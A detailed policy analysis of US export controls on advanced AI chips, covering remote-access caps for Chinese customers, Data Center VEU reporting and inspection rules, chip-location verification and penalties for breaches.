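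The customer with 700 chips at one site and 100 at another has the same 800 chips whether or not the sites are linked. Morrison Foerster describe linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads "and" replicate data as a unified whole. Katten's summary has "or" in place of "and". Two sites that run separate jobs but store each other's backups replicate data without sharing any chips, so they could count as linked under Katten's wording but not under Morrison Foerster's. "As a unified whole" suggests that BIS meant closer cooperation, with software that treats both sites as one pool and moves jobs between them. On that reading, two sites that share only a billing system would be separate.

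An operator might respond by disconnecting the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest of its network. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating such customers. But if an isolated site serves only Chinese customers, a single customer may well use more than half of it, in which case the older control applies.

A restricted customer can also rent 700 chips from each of two unrelated operators, for a total of 1,400. Neither operator has exceeded the limit or can easily find out about the other. Training one model across both sites would be slow, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. But the customer could train a model at one site and run it at the other with little loss.

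It is unclear whether the limit applies to two unrelated customers separately or together. In its summary of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refers to computing power supplied to "companies" headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau, but a few pages later it refers to "an entity". WilmerHale writes that BIS counts the access that covered "companies" receive, which suggests one total for all of them. Katten describes a cap on what a data center provides to "a" restricted company, and advises operators to keep a separate count for each customer group.

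Counting each company separately would let a data center rent 700 H100s to each of ten Chinese companies, 7,000 in all, which fits badly with a rule meant to keep large amounts of computing power from China. With a single total, however, a global cloud provider could exceed the limit by renting one chip to each of 758 Chinese customers, none of which could train anything important. A single total seems the better reading, because the test applies to everything the data center provides, but BIS, which is taking comments until mid-January 2027, needs to settle the point. Until it does, the safe course for an operator is to add up the computing power it supplies to all its restricted customers.

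### A limit on speed

TPP measures how fast chips can calculate, so a cap set in TPP limits how fast a restricted company can compute but not how much it can compute in total. A small cluster can still perform all the operations needed to train a model if it runs for long enough.

Take 758 H100s that work with 16-bit numbers, as developers commonly do in training. Each chip can perform about 989 trillion operations per second at its peak. Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so 40% of the peak is a reasonable assumption. A year has about 31.5 million seconds:

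758 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 31.5 million ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 operations.

This is a little under a tenth of 10^26, the level at which the Diffusion Rule would have controlled a closed model's weights. The cluster would need more than ten years to reach that level, or just over five with 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation. A company would need about 8,000 H100s, more than ten times the cap, to reach it in one year with 16-bit numbers.

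The cap therefore keeps a restricted company from training a model of that size in any useful time at a single data center, but it still allows smaller, impressive projects. DeepSeek reported that the final training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. A cluster of 757 H100s, which provides 6.6 million chip-hours a year, could repeat that run in about five months without a licence, though the earlier experiments would take extra time. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations, so a fixed cap permits better models each year.

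A limit on speed also ignores how long the chips are used. Under a literal reading, a data center exceeds the limit if it gives a Chinese company 758 H100s for one hour, but not if it gives the company 757 for ten years, which is enough for more than 80,000 times as much work. A limit in chip-hours per month or per year would track the amount of work more closely, and cloud providers already record chip-hours for billing. But suppliers need to know before a shipment whether it requires a licence, and they can predict how many chips a tenant will have more easily than how long the tenant will use them. BIS could have combined the two, with a cap in TPP for deciding about shipments and a yearly chip-hour limit for the data center to monitor.

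### Whether BIS can regulate renting

An operator that accepted a cap in exchange for easier access to chips under VEU status would have little basis for arguing that BIS had no power over its rentals. Section 744.24 applies to companies that made no such agreement, and lawyers disagree about whether BIS can impose all of it.

BIS's powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it control exports, reexports and in-country transfers of goods, software and technology. Renting out computing power looks more like a service, which is how BIS treated it in 2009 and 2014. WilmerHale notes that BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it authority over remote access, so critics can reasonably question whether it already had that authority.

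The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), the bill would let BIS regulate foreign persons' access to controlled items through the internet or cloud services. It would also cover some rentals that the November rule does not. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* says the bill aims to bring certain foreign access to computers in the United States under export controls. A companion bill was before the Senate, but the Act had not become law by 18 November. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will have to start again.

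BIS responds that it is still regulating chips, and it calls the new control a "logical extension" of the existing ones. The argument is stronger for some parts of the rule than for others.

The legal basis for these limits is strongest for new shipments. BIS has long required licences for ordinarily harmless goods when the exporter knows that the buyer will use them for, say, a missile programme. Section 744.24 works in the same way, and the use that triggers the requirement is renting computing power to restricted companies. The shipment to the data center is an export even if a Chinese customer receives nothing.

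Chips already abroad are a harder case. The EAR define an in-country transfer as a change in end use or end user within the same foreign country, and BIS says that starting to serve restricted companies above the threshold is such a change. The operator could reply that it is still the end user and still uses the chips for the same purpose, renting them out. The wording of the definition supports BIS, but BIS spent years telling cloud companies that a remote customer was not receiving an export.

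The 90-day deadline has the weakest legal basis. If a data center in Johor has served the same Chinese company since 2024 and changes nothing, there is no new export, and it is hard to identify a transfer. WilmerHale notes that BIS did not identify which prohibition the required license would lift. The threat of future restrictions may still secure compliance, because BIS can clearly deny the data center more chips.

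BIS also claims that part of this is not new. It says the 2023 control on chips "for an entity" in China "is not, and has never been" limited to cases in which that entity received the goods, and that companies in violation should report themselves. A data center that rented most of its chips to a Chinese company, believing this was lawful, may now learn that its supplier needed a licence three years ago. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments "contestable". In any penalty case, the supplier could cite BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions to argue that it had no fair warning. The opinions would help less if the Chinese company chose or paid for the chips, because that would look much more like an ordinary purchase through an intermediary.

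Courts may take a long time to settle whether BIS had the power to make this rule. The 2018 Act exempts BIS's export-control decisions from most of the general law under which companies challenge federal agencies, so the most likely challenge is from a company fighting a penalty. Few companies want to do that, particularly if they depend on BIS for future licences, so most will probably follow the rule even if BIS lacked the power to make it.

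### Whether operators can identify the final user

Any cap, whether in a grant letter or a regulation, depends on the operator knowing who its customers are. An operator can feasibly identify a single large customer. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, 758 H100s cost about $13 million a year. A customer that spends that much signs a contract, negotiates over price and pays from a bank account, and the operator can reasonably demand its ownership records before granting access.

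Splitting the order makes the task much harder. A restricted company could set up 20 firms in several countries and have each rent 40 chips. None would stand out by size. The operator would have to notice that the firms shared a director, a payment account or an office address, or that their programs exchanged data. Katten's advice to count computing power by customer group is sensible, but it works only after the operator has recognized the group.

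The operator can tell roughly what customers are doing from how they use the chips. In a large training run, hundreds of chips work close to full speed for weeks and exchange data constantly, while a chatbot's load usually rises and falls with its users' waking hours. These patterns don't show whom a customer is working for. The operator usually has no right to read the customer's data, and a customer that rents whole servers can encrypt most of it.

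A data center may rent 2,000 chips to a broker that divides them among its own clients, and may never learn those clients' names. Katten recommends contract terms that ban resale and use by restricted companies, and that let the data center audit its customers and cut them off. These terms give an honest broker a reason to check its clients and give the data center grounds to act once it finds a problem, but they do not help it find one. A data center that takes section 744.24 seriously may decide to stop dealing with brokers that will not identify their clients.

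The operator then has to pass the information to the chip supplier, which is a problem even if the operator is honest. Customer lists are valuable, and the supplier may sell its own cloud services or supply the operator's competitors. Privacy law in the operator's country may also restrict what the operator can disclose about the individuals who own its customers. BIS asks for "sufficient information" about the data center's checks and does not appear to require a full list of names, so a description of the screening method, with details only for doubtful customers, might be enough. An independent auditor could also examine the list and report to the supplier without handing it over.

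Pressure for such checks is growing beyond this rule. When BIS eased its policy on some chip sales to China, it required similar screening against unauthorized remote access (Federal Register, 2026). In *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (Wise, 2026), a partner at Crowell & Moring tells cloud companies with foreign users to expect more customer verification and more paperwork for each transaction.

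Under Data Center VEU, the End-User Review Committee would have judged how well an operator screened its tenants, but section 744.24 leaves that judgment to the chip supplier, which makes money only if it accepts the operator's answers. The presumption of knowledge gives the supplier a strong reason to turn away an operator that doesn't answer, but a much weaker reason to question a plausible answer.

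## Reports, records and on-site inspection

Under Data Center VEU, the operator had to report directly to BIS on its customers, and BIS could compare the reports with other records and send officials to the site. No data center appears to have filed a report or hosted a review under these rules, so the best evidence on how the rules would have worked comes from General VEU in China and from BIS's ordinary checks on exports.

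### The operator's reports

Section 748.15(f) of the EAR required a report every six months. The Bureau of Industry and Security asked each data center to include, "as appropriate":

- its current inventory of the items it had received;
- the dates when they arrived and who took delivery;
- a description of how it was using its computing power;
- a list of current customers, with a description of their use.

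The report on January to June was due on 15 July, and the report on the rest of the year on 15 January.

An operator that broke a computing limit on 2 January would not have had to account for it in a report until mid-July. By then, a customer with 757 H100s could have repeated DeepSeek's V3 training run. The separate duty to report material changes promptly might have revealed the violation sooner, but only if the operator was willing to report it.

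It was also unclear whether reports had to include customers who had left during the reporting period. If a customer rented 2,000 chips from February to May and then left, the July report's coverage of the whole half-year suggests that the customer belonged in it, but the regulation required information only on "current" customers. According to the October 2024 Federal Register notice, each authorization would specify what the reports must include, so BIS could have settled the point in the grant letter.

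Suppliers created a second set of records. Foreign companies that reexported chips to a data center had to report the chips' destination, quantity, value and classification twice a year. In the Federal Register notice, the required details also include any intermediate consignees, the companies that handle goods on the way, but the regulation leaves them out. The omission is odd, since an intermediary is an obvious place for chips to go missing. Every supplier also had to give the data center a written list of what it was shipping, and both had to keep the list.

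BIS could have compared suppliers' records with the operator's reports. It did something similar for General VEU, for which GAO described reviews every six months that drew on the holder's reports, intelligence, and export declarations filed by US companies. If suppliers' records show 10,000 chips and the operator lists 9,990, BIS can ask about the other ten. But an operator that has sold ten chips to a smuggler can still list them as installed. The records would then match, and someone would have to inspect the servers to discover that the chips were missing.

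### The chip accounting of January 2025

Paragraph 10 of Supplement No. 10 added a requirement that every holder send BIS and other agencies a "complete facility-specific chip accounting" each 1 February and 1 August. The accounting also covered the holder's parents and subsidiaries. The regulation kept the January and July reports, so an operator would have filed four reports a year, in two pairs, with the reports in each pair due about two weeks apart.

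The operator had to state the quantities and types of chips it had bought, transferred and installed. It also had to explain attrition, meaning chips it no longer had because of loss, damage, failure, relocation or resale. A dishonest operator would probably report diverted chips as failures, because AI chips fail often. In 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s, Meta recorded 148 interruptions from faulty chips. Not every fault destroys a chip, but an operator with 10,000 chips could report dozens of failures in six months without arousing suspicion. To check these reports, BIS would have had to ask for the failed chips or for the manufacturer's receipts for them.

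Paragraph 10 also seems to contain a drafting error. The clause on installed chips covered data centers everywhere except Macau, the D:5 countries "and countries not listed" among the low-risk ones, so read literally it included chips in Germany but not in Oman. BIS probably meant the reverse. The error would have done limited harm, because the next clause required a breakdown of computing power for every country outside Macau and the D:5 group.

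None of these provisions mentions serial numbers. Without them, an inspector can count chips but cannot tell whether they are the ones the supplier shipped. BIS could have demanded serial numbers in the grant letter or obtained them from the manufacturer.

### Records and self-reporting

Under paragraph 11, the operator had to monitor its own compliance continuously and notify BIS if it failed to meet any requirement. BIS set no deadline for this notice, although it set a 30-day deadline for reporting a stolen chip. The operator also had to keep "all records in conjunction with these conditions" for five years and produce them on request.

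The scope of "all records" is unclear. Contracts, delivery notes and staff checks plainly qualify. Paragraph 15 separately required logs of how customers used the systems, and if those count too, the operator would have had to store five years of them. That would be expensive for a large cloud provider, but without the logs, an investigator looking in 2029 into a training run from 2026 would have little evidence.

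Several provisions, differing in scope, gave US officials the right to see these records on site. Section 748.15(f)(2) allowed visits to review the suppliers' certifications and the information in the semiannual reports. On a narrow reading, officials could check the inventory under that paragraph but not whether guards were on duty at night. In Supplement No. 8, the Bureau of Industry and Security required every applicant to sign a broader statement, agreeing to let US officials verify compliance with the conditions of its authorization. Paragraph 11 added a duty to cooperate with audits of records and facilities.

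These reporting duties ended with the removal of Data Center VEU. National Law Review notes that BIS now expects chip suppliers to keep records of their customer checks. BIS can still examine those records, but they come from a company that has never run the data center.

### Visits before approval, on-site reviews and end-use checks

BIS uses different names for visits with different purposes.

| Visit | When it happens | What officials check |
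|---|---|---|
| Visit before VEU approval | While the End-User Review Committee considers the application | Whether the site and its operator match the application |
| On-site review | After the company has VEU status | Whether the company is meeting its conditions |
| Pre-license check | Before a licensed shipment | Whether the recipient is genuine |
| Post-shipment verification | After a shipment | Whether the goods are at the right place and in the stated use |

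BIS calls the last two "end-use checks", as the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2026) explains in an audit of controls on Russia and Belarus.

On-site verification before approval was optional in practice. The regulation required the committee only to consider "the need for" a visit, and the committee approved the first five Chinese holders without one. The law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Revives VEU Export Program for China and India* nevertheless lists on-site verification among the steps a company had to pass before approval.

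Holders had to accept on-site reviews, but BIS was not required to conduct them. GAO reported that officials might choose sites based on the volume of goods, their military value, intelligence about them, the location, or the company's ownership or licensing history.

In a post-shipment verification, an officer inspects the goods or the records of what happened to them, and confirms their location and use. An on-site review could be much broader, covering everything the company had promised. According to GAO, the letters that granted General VEU status also specified what reviewers might do, so two holders could have faced quite different visits. GAO could not publish the details because the law protected the letters from disclosure.

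For an AI data center, the broader visit is much more useful. A post-shipment verification can confirm that 10,000 chips are in Muscat and that the operator is renting them out as it said it would, but the operator could pass that check even if most of its tenants were Chinese companies.

### What a visit can and cannot establish

Inspectors who spend two days at the Omani data center can count servers, compare serial numbers with the supplier's records, check whether the doors are locked, and see who is on guard. To find out who was on guard on an earlier night, they need duty rosters, badge records or camera footage, all of which the operator keeps.

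Serial numbers alone do not prove that the chips are present. Nvidia's management software can list the chips in a server within seconds, but the operator controls the machine that displays the list. A printed label is easy to copy onto an empty case. Inspectors get better evidence by opening some servers themselves, or by having each chip answer a challenge with a cryptographic key built in by the manufacturer.

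Past use is harder to establish, because an inspector who sees the chips running today cannot tell what they were computing last winter. The logs may show this if the operator recorded enough and has not altered them. Electricity bills don't show which customer used the power or for what, but they give an independent check on total use, since 10,000 H100s need roughly 13 megawatts at full load. If the operator claims that half its chips stood idle all winter, its bills for those months should be correspondingly lower.

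Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training, and that the developer keep a record of the training run. An inspector could later repeat short parts of the run and check whether they produced the same fingerprints. This would give evidence about past training, but it would need special firmware and the developer's cooperation. The Data Center VEU rules did not require anything like it.

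On-site inspections are least effective at revealing who is behind a customer. A Singaporean company that rents chips in an Omani data center may have a valid registration, a signed contract and a record of paying on time, and still be working for a developer in Shenzhen. Inspectors might find no sign of this in the server hall. They can ask why a firm with three employees rents 700 chips, but they need bank records, company registers or intelligence to trace the money.

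Intermediaries can also hide where chips physically end up. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 describes a criminal case, announced in March 2026, over $2.5 billion of servers made by the American company Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that three people conspired to send the servers to China through cut-out companies in Southeast Asia, but the allegations have not yet been tried. In such a scheme, a check of the first buyer's paperwork could find nothing wrong.

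### How many chips to check

Inspectors do not have to check every chip. Suppose that 100 of a site's 10,000 chips are missing and an inspector checks 300 serial numbers, chosen at random from the supplier's list. Each missing chip has a 3% chance of being among the 300. The chance that all 100 missing chips escape the check is roughly

(1 − 0.03)^100 = 0.97^100 ≈ 0.05,

so the inspector finds at least one gap about 95% of the time. If only ten chips are missing, the chance that all of them escape is 0.97^10, or about 0.74, and the inspector finds a gap only about 26% of the time. To raise that to 95%, the inspector would have to check about 2,600 chips, more than a quarter of the site.

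These figures depend on how the inspector picks the chips. Many AI servers hold eight chips, so the quickest way to check about 300 is to open 38 servers and read the numbers on all eight chips in each. But thieves are likely to take whole servers. If 12 of the 1,250 servers (96 chips) are missing, checking 38 servers has only about a 31% chance of finding a gap. Checking one chip in each of 300 servers raises the chance to about 96%, but the inspector has to open 300 servers instead of 38.

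The operator must not choose the sample of chips to be checked or learn it in advance, since it could then borrow chips from another site or prepare only a few racks. The inspector must also follow up on every chip that is on the supplier's list but missing from the site. Because chips fail and need repair, some will always be elsewhere, so a missing chip is only a reason to ask for proof of where it went.

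A smuggling network could collect 800 H100s by taking ten from each of 80 data centers. The loss at any one site may not matter much, because nobody can train a leading model on ten chips. Full checks of 300 chips at five of the 80 sites would find at least one gap about 78% of the time. A few visits can therefore reveal a large scheme if officials compare the results between sites, because one missing chip in Muscat would seem like a clerical error on its own.

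### Consent from the host government

Under international law, US officials need the host state's consent to act as officials on its territory, so a company's invitation into its building is not enough. Some states enforce this rule against individuals. Switzerland, whose data centers needed approval under the Diffusion Rule, makes it a crime to carry out official acts there for a foreign state without permission.

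In October 2007, during the first months of General VEU, BIS approved the first five holders in China, all of which had agreed to on-site reviews. But that same month, China's Ministry of Commerce announced that Chinese entities could not host foreign officials for export-control interviews or investigations without its permission. It also asked BIS to approve no more holders until the two governments had agreed on terms.

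An older arrangement already covered ordinary checks. According to GAO, China restricted the number and scope of post-shipment visits before 2004. In April 2004, the US and Chinese governments reached an understanding on end-use visits. USINFO (2004), a US government information service, presented it as a way to make sure that exports reached their intended recipients. The text is classified and did not mention VEU status, which BIS had not yet created.

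BIS tried to use the 2004 understanding as a stopgap, but China required an official End-User Statement for each shipment under it, which the VEU rules did not. In April 2008 BIS asked the five holders to obtain these statements voluntarily. One holder told GAO that some suppliers preferred to keep using ordinary licences rather than do the extra paperwork, which defeated the purpose of the status.

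By September 2008, BIS had asked for one on-site review, and the two governments had postponed it. BIS had no final procedures for choosing sites. Its officer in Beijing told GAO that it was unclear how a review would work. GAO recommended suspending the program in China until BIS had both an agreement and procedures.

Commerce rejected GAO's criticism, arguing that the 2004 understanding covered every inspection related to export controls in China and that BIS had to design each review around the company. Commerce may have been right about the understanding, but no VEU review had taken place. GAO had the better case on procedures, since general rules for all visits do not prevent officials from adding questions for a particular company.

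The dispute nearly ended the program. A blog post by the export lawyer Burns (2008) reported that in December 2008 BIS insisted it had been able to visit sites in China, but conceded that it might suspend the program if it could not formalize the procedures. The two sides signed an agreement on 12 January 2009. The trade newsletter WTTL's *VEU Deal with Chinese Could Clear Five More Applications* (2009) reported that BIS could now audit holders' compliance records and interview their employees. Previously, officials could only confirm that goods were in the right place and being used as approved.

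The extra powers matter especially for data centers, because an engineer who set up a customer's account may know who really gives the instructions, something inspectors cannot learn from the servers.

Agreement on these terms came 15 months after the first approvals. WTTL added that five more applications had passed review but waited more than a year because of the stalemate. The agreement allowed approvals to resume. BIS approved another Chinese holder in April 2009 and the first Indian one in July, according to the US-China Business Council's *The Struggles of Shipping Dual-Use Goods to China*.

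China kept a role in each visit. *Addition to the List of Validated End-Users*, the notice in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approved a later Chinese holder, states that BIS would inform the Ministry of Commerce if a review was warranted. If the ministry then tells the company, the company has time to prepare. Advance notice hardly matters for a machine tool bolted to a factory floor, but a data center operator could use a week's warning to move a customer's jobs elsewhere.

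Under a policy dating from October 2022, BIS puts pressure on companies whose governments delay a check. If the check has not taken place within 60 days of BIS's request, BIS starts to put the company on the Unverified List, which brings extra paperwork for anyone exporting to it. Kurland (2024), a senior BIS enforcement official, told the Senate that BIS added 31 parties in China in 2023 for failing to schedule checks in time. The policy gives a government a reason to cooperate if it cares about the company, but the company may have done nothing wrong.

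Most governments that wanted AI data centers would probably have been more willing than China to admit inspectors. For a National VEU outside the low-risk countries, Supplement No. 10 also required an arrangement between the two governments, which gave BIS a chance to settle notice periods, interviews and access to logs before the first chip arrived. The Supplement did not expressly require such an arrangement for a Universal VEU, so an American cloud company might have opened a site in a country that had never agreed to let US officials inspect it.

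### BIS's capacity to inspect

BIS's visits abroad depend mainly on its export control officers, who work from US embassies and consulates. BIS has few of them, and published counts differ. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) put the number at 12 in June 2025. The findings in a July 2025 U.S. House bill gave 11 and noted that dozens of countries had no officer assigned. The Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge* reported that a single officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

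The number has since grown. Kessler (2026), the head of BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that the bureau had 25 enforcement officials overseas and wanted 65. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027* describes the 40 extra posts as export control officers, so the existing 25 probably are too. If so, BIS roughly doubled its overseas presence in a year, although these figures may count funded posts rather than filled ones.

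In fiscal year 2025, BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, up from more than 1,400 in 60 countries the year before. Only 54 of the 1,840 took place before a shipment. Export control officers did about 88% of the total, or some 1,620 checks. Divided among 12 officers, that is

1,620 ÷ 12 = 135 checks each,

or one every 1.7 working days, including travel and paperwork. A check of 300 randomly chosen servers would not fit into that schedule. At five minutes per server, it would take one person 25 hours before anyone had looked at a log or interviewed a customer manager. Sending a team would help, and the holder's signed consent covered all US government officials, so BIS could have borrowed specialists from the Departments of Energy or Defense.

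Other Commerce staff carry out some of the remaining checks. A 2025 GAO study of firearms exports found that BIS had not given these staff guidance, so BIS could not be sure they were qualified or impartial. Experience inspecting firearms is unlikely to teach someone what to look for in a cloud provider's access logs.

A visit also achieves little if nobody acts on the result. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 642 post-shipment checks in China and Hong Kong for fiscal years 2020 to 2024, against 9.3 million exports, or less than 0.01%. That percentage overstates the problem, because most exports are ordinary goods that need no licence.

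It is more worrying that 99 of the 642 checks were still open in BIS's case system, including 23 that officers had never carried out. The other 76 had stayed open past BIS's own deadlines, half of them for more than a year. As a result, BIS had failed to put the Chinese parties in 13 cases on its internal watch list, which triggers closer scrutiny of future exports. Managers learned of the backlog only from the auditors, partly because the software could not send reminders about overdue checks.

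BIS accepted the auditors' recommendations, and better software and supervision could fix much of this. But BIS had already selected and approved these checks. Inspections of data centers would have depended on the same officers and case system. The semiannual reports would have added to the work, since someone would have had to read each one and notice when a customer's name had disappeared.

### Checking location from a distance

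A chip could also report its own location, which would reduce the need for visits. The usual method is a more secure form of the ping-time test that BIS suggested to applicants for National VEU. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key built into its hardware and sends it back, and the server times the round trip. The random number prevents the chip from preparing an answer in advance, and the signature shows which chip replied.

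Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so the greatest possible distance is

½ × round-trip time × 200 kilometres per millisecond.

If a chip answers a server in Muscat over fibre within 4 milliseconds, it is at most 400 kilometres away. This rules out China, but not Iran, whose coast is roughly 200 kilometres across the sea from Muscat. A reply in under 2 milliseconds would rule out Iran as well. Radio signals travel through air about 50% faster than light travels through fibre, so a cautious verifier would allow for a greater distance. Servers in several cities can narrow the area further.

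Nearly all errors lengthen the round trip and make the chip seem further away than it is. Cables take detours, busy routers delay the signal, and the chip needs time to sign. A short delay is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, but a long one may just mean a bad connection. The server can repeat the test many times and use the fastest reply.

A smuggler cannot cheat by placing a relay in Muscat that forwards the query to a chip in Shenzhen, because the round trip through fibre takes more than 50 milliseconds. Copying the chip's secret key into a device in Muscat would work, and the chip's owner has plenty of time to try to extract the key. The smuggler can also disconnect the chip from the network. Some honest operators do the same to protect hospital or government data, so a missing reply doesn't prove that anyone has moved the chip.

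Location checks would work best together with visits. The location checks can cover all 10,000 chips every day, whereas an inspector who checks 300 at random will probably not notice that ten are missing. If 60 chips stop replying, the inspector can go straight to those 60. But a chip that never leaves Muscat passes every location test, even if a Chinese company rents it through a shell company in Singapore.

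Nvidia has built its own version of this method. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the company had developed software, starting with its Blackwell generation, that estimates a chip's location from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers. The software also helps customers monitor their chips' performance, but installation is optional, so a smuggler would leave it off. BIS could make it more useful by requiring installation as a licence condition and asking to see the results.

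Nvidia opposes any mandatory feature for disabling its chips remotely, arguing that attackers would exploit it. A location check does not require such a feature, but foreign buyers may not trust that it is absent. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, after American lawmakers called for tracking features. Buyers in other countries might also turn to Chinese chips if they thought the US government could monitor their data centers.

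The Chip Security Act would make location checks compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced a version in the House. As introduced, the bill would require advanced AI chips to be equipped, before export, with a way to verify their location, starting six months after it became law. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had gone to the wrong place or user, or that someone had tampered with it. As of early December 2026, the bill does not appear to have become law, and it faces the same January deadline as the Remote Access Security Act.

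## What happens when a condition is broken

A company that broke a condition of its VEU status broke the law, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids conduct contrary to an authorization issued under the EAR. BIS could change or withdraw the status, seek penalties, or do both.

### From tighter conditions to prison

| Measure | Who decides | What they must show | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
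| Revised conditions | BIS and the End-User Review Committee | No set ground | The company keeps its status on stricter terms |
| Suspension | BIS and the committee | No set ground | Shipments under the status stop for a time |
| Removal from the list | The committee, by majority | No set ground | An item, a site or the whole company loses the status |
| Refusal of later licences or chip allocations | BIS and the other reviewing agencies | Reasons under the review policy | The company may get no new chips by any route |
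| Entity List designation | The committee, by majority | Reasonable cause to believe there is a risk | Suppliers need a licence that BIS often refuses |
| Civil penalty | BIS | A violation, but not intent | A fine, and possibly a ban on taking part in exports |
| Criminal penalty | A federal court | A wilful violation, beyond reasonable doubt | Up to $1 million per violation and, for individuals, 20 years in prison |

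The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 748.15 Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)* allowed officials to revoke an authorization "entirely or in part". For example, they could stop deliveries to a site in Muscat but let them continue to the company's other sites. Partial revocation mattered most for Universal VEU, where one approval covered data centers in many countries.

Losing VEU status did not by itself prevent a company from getting chips, because its suppliers could still apply for ordinary licences. Under paragraph 19 of Supplement No. 10, however, a breach could also lead to refusal of later licences and chip allocations, which were shares of the computing power that a country could import under the Diffusion Rule.

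The same committee that approved VEU holders also decides who goes on the Entity List. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024), the committee needs specific facts that give reasonable cause to believe that a company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. It can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, so a single department can keep a company on the list even when the others want to remove it.

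The Act sets the maximum civil penalty at $300,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. By 2025, inflation adjustments had raised the fixed amount to $374,474. For large deals, twice the transaction value is far higher than that. In February 2026, Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million over shipments worth some $126 million to SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker on the Entity List.

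Being put on the Entity List could easily be worse for a data center than a fine. An operator can pay a fine and keep operating, but one that cannot buy new chips or spare parts will eventually have to close or switch to Chinese hardware.

### Who is liable

The operator is liable if it breaks the conditions of its status. BIS does not have to prove intent in a civil case, so an operator may be fined even if a customer deceived it, although BIS reduces penalties for companies that had good controls and disclosed the problem. In a criminal case, prosecutors have to prove that the operator acted wilfully.

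A supplier is liable for its own shipments. It breaks the rules if it ships before receiving the data center's certification, or after BIS removes the data center from the list, even by mistake. It is not normally liable for a customer that the data center hid from it.

To hold a parent company liable, BIS would have to show that it ordered, caused or helped with the violation; owning the operator is not enough. But the operator could lose its status because of its parent even if the parent committed no offence, since Supplement No. 10 included conditions on the parent's owners and business partners.

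The customer is liable if it caused the violation, for instance by renting chips under a false name. If that customer is a Chinese company already on the Entity List, with no assets in the United States, BIS has little left to threaten it with.

Similarly, BIS can fine a foreign operator, such as a company in Oman, but it may struggle to collect unless the operator has American assets or wants to keep buying American goods. Its power comes mainly from controlling the operator's access to future chips.

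In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security also warned that countries that tolerate evasion of the remote-access rule could face import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips, or a lower status in the US export control system. A data center that follows the rules could then lose its chip supply because its government failed to stop evasion by another data center.

### A listed company's engineers use the chips

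Suppose the Omani operator's grant letter requires it to refuse access to anyone working for a party on the Entity List. A software firm in Dubai rents 500 H100s from the operator. For three weeks, engineers at a Chinese company on the list use the chips through the Dubai firm's accounts. Then the operator's security team traces the logins to Shenzhen.

If "access" includes logging in, the operator has broken the access condition. The access ban has no minimum, so it applies even though 500 chips may be below the computing threshold in the operator's letter. Without the access condition, the operator might not have broken any rule, because the Entity List restricts shipments, not rentals.

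#### Who has to report it

The operator has to tell BIS promptly. The breach is very probably a material change under section 748.15, and paragraph 11 of Supplement No. 10 also required holders to report their own failures. Neither the chip supplier nor the Dubai firm has a general duty to report another company's violation, and the Dubai firm has a strong reason not to.

The operator may be tempted to close the account and say nothing. If BIS finds out, it can treat deliberately hiding a significant violation as a reason for a larger penalty. But operators will still be tempted to stay silent if BIS revokes the status of every operator that reports a breach. BIS would do better to respond to a prompt and honest report with tighter conditions, such as a ban on customers that resell computing power, and to revoke status only for concealment or repeated failures.

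#### What BIS can do at once

BIS can suspend the authorization without waiting for a court or proving the whole case. It can also notify a supplier that particular shipments need a licence. If it believes another violation is imminent, it can issue a temporary denial order without a prior hearing. The order bars a company from dealing in goods covered by the EAR for up to 180 days. The committee can vote to put the Dubai firm on the Entity List.

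The operator would have little opportunity to contest its removal from the VEU list. Companies can usually appeal BIS decisions within the Commerce Department, but the appeal rules exclude changes to regulations. BIS removes a VEU by amending a regulation, so the exclusion probably applies.

The size of a fine would depend on what BIS counts as the transaction. At $2 per chip-hour, the rental is worth

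500 chips × 504 hours × $2 = $504,000,

so the maximum penalty for a single violation is about $1 million. If the transaction is instead the purchase of the 500 chips, at about $23,500 each, the value is nearly $12 million and the maximum is about $23.5 million. The rental seems the more natural reading, since the operator bought the chips lawfully and only the later use broke a condition. BIS could argue for the higher figure on the ground that the operator obtained the chips in return for its promises.

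#### What happens to the chips

Chips already in transit might still arrive, because BIS often lets shipments under way continue when it restricts a company. It did so even for companies it put on the Entity List in November 2026 over the risk of chip diversion. According to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*, those shipments could continue if they arrived within 30 days. BIS does not have to allow this, and in a serious case it could order the supplier to turn the shipment around.

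Chips already in the server hall stay there. Section 748.15 contained no procedure for recovering them, and US officials cannot seize property in Oman without help from the Omani authorities. The operator still needs permission to sell the chips abroad.

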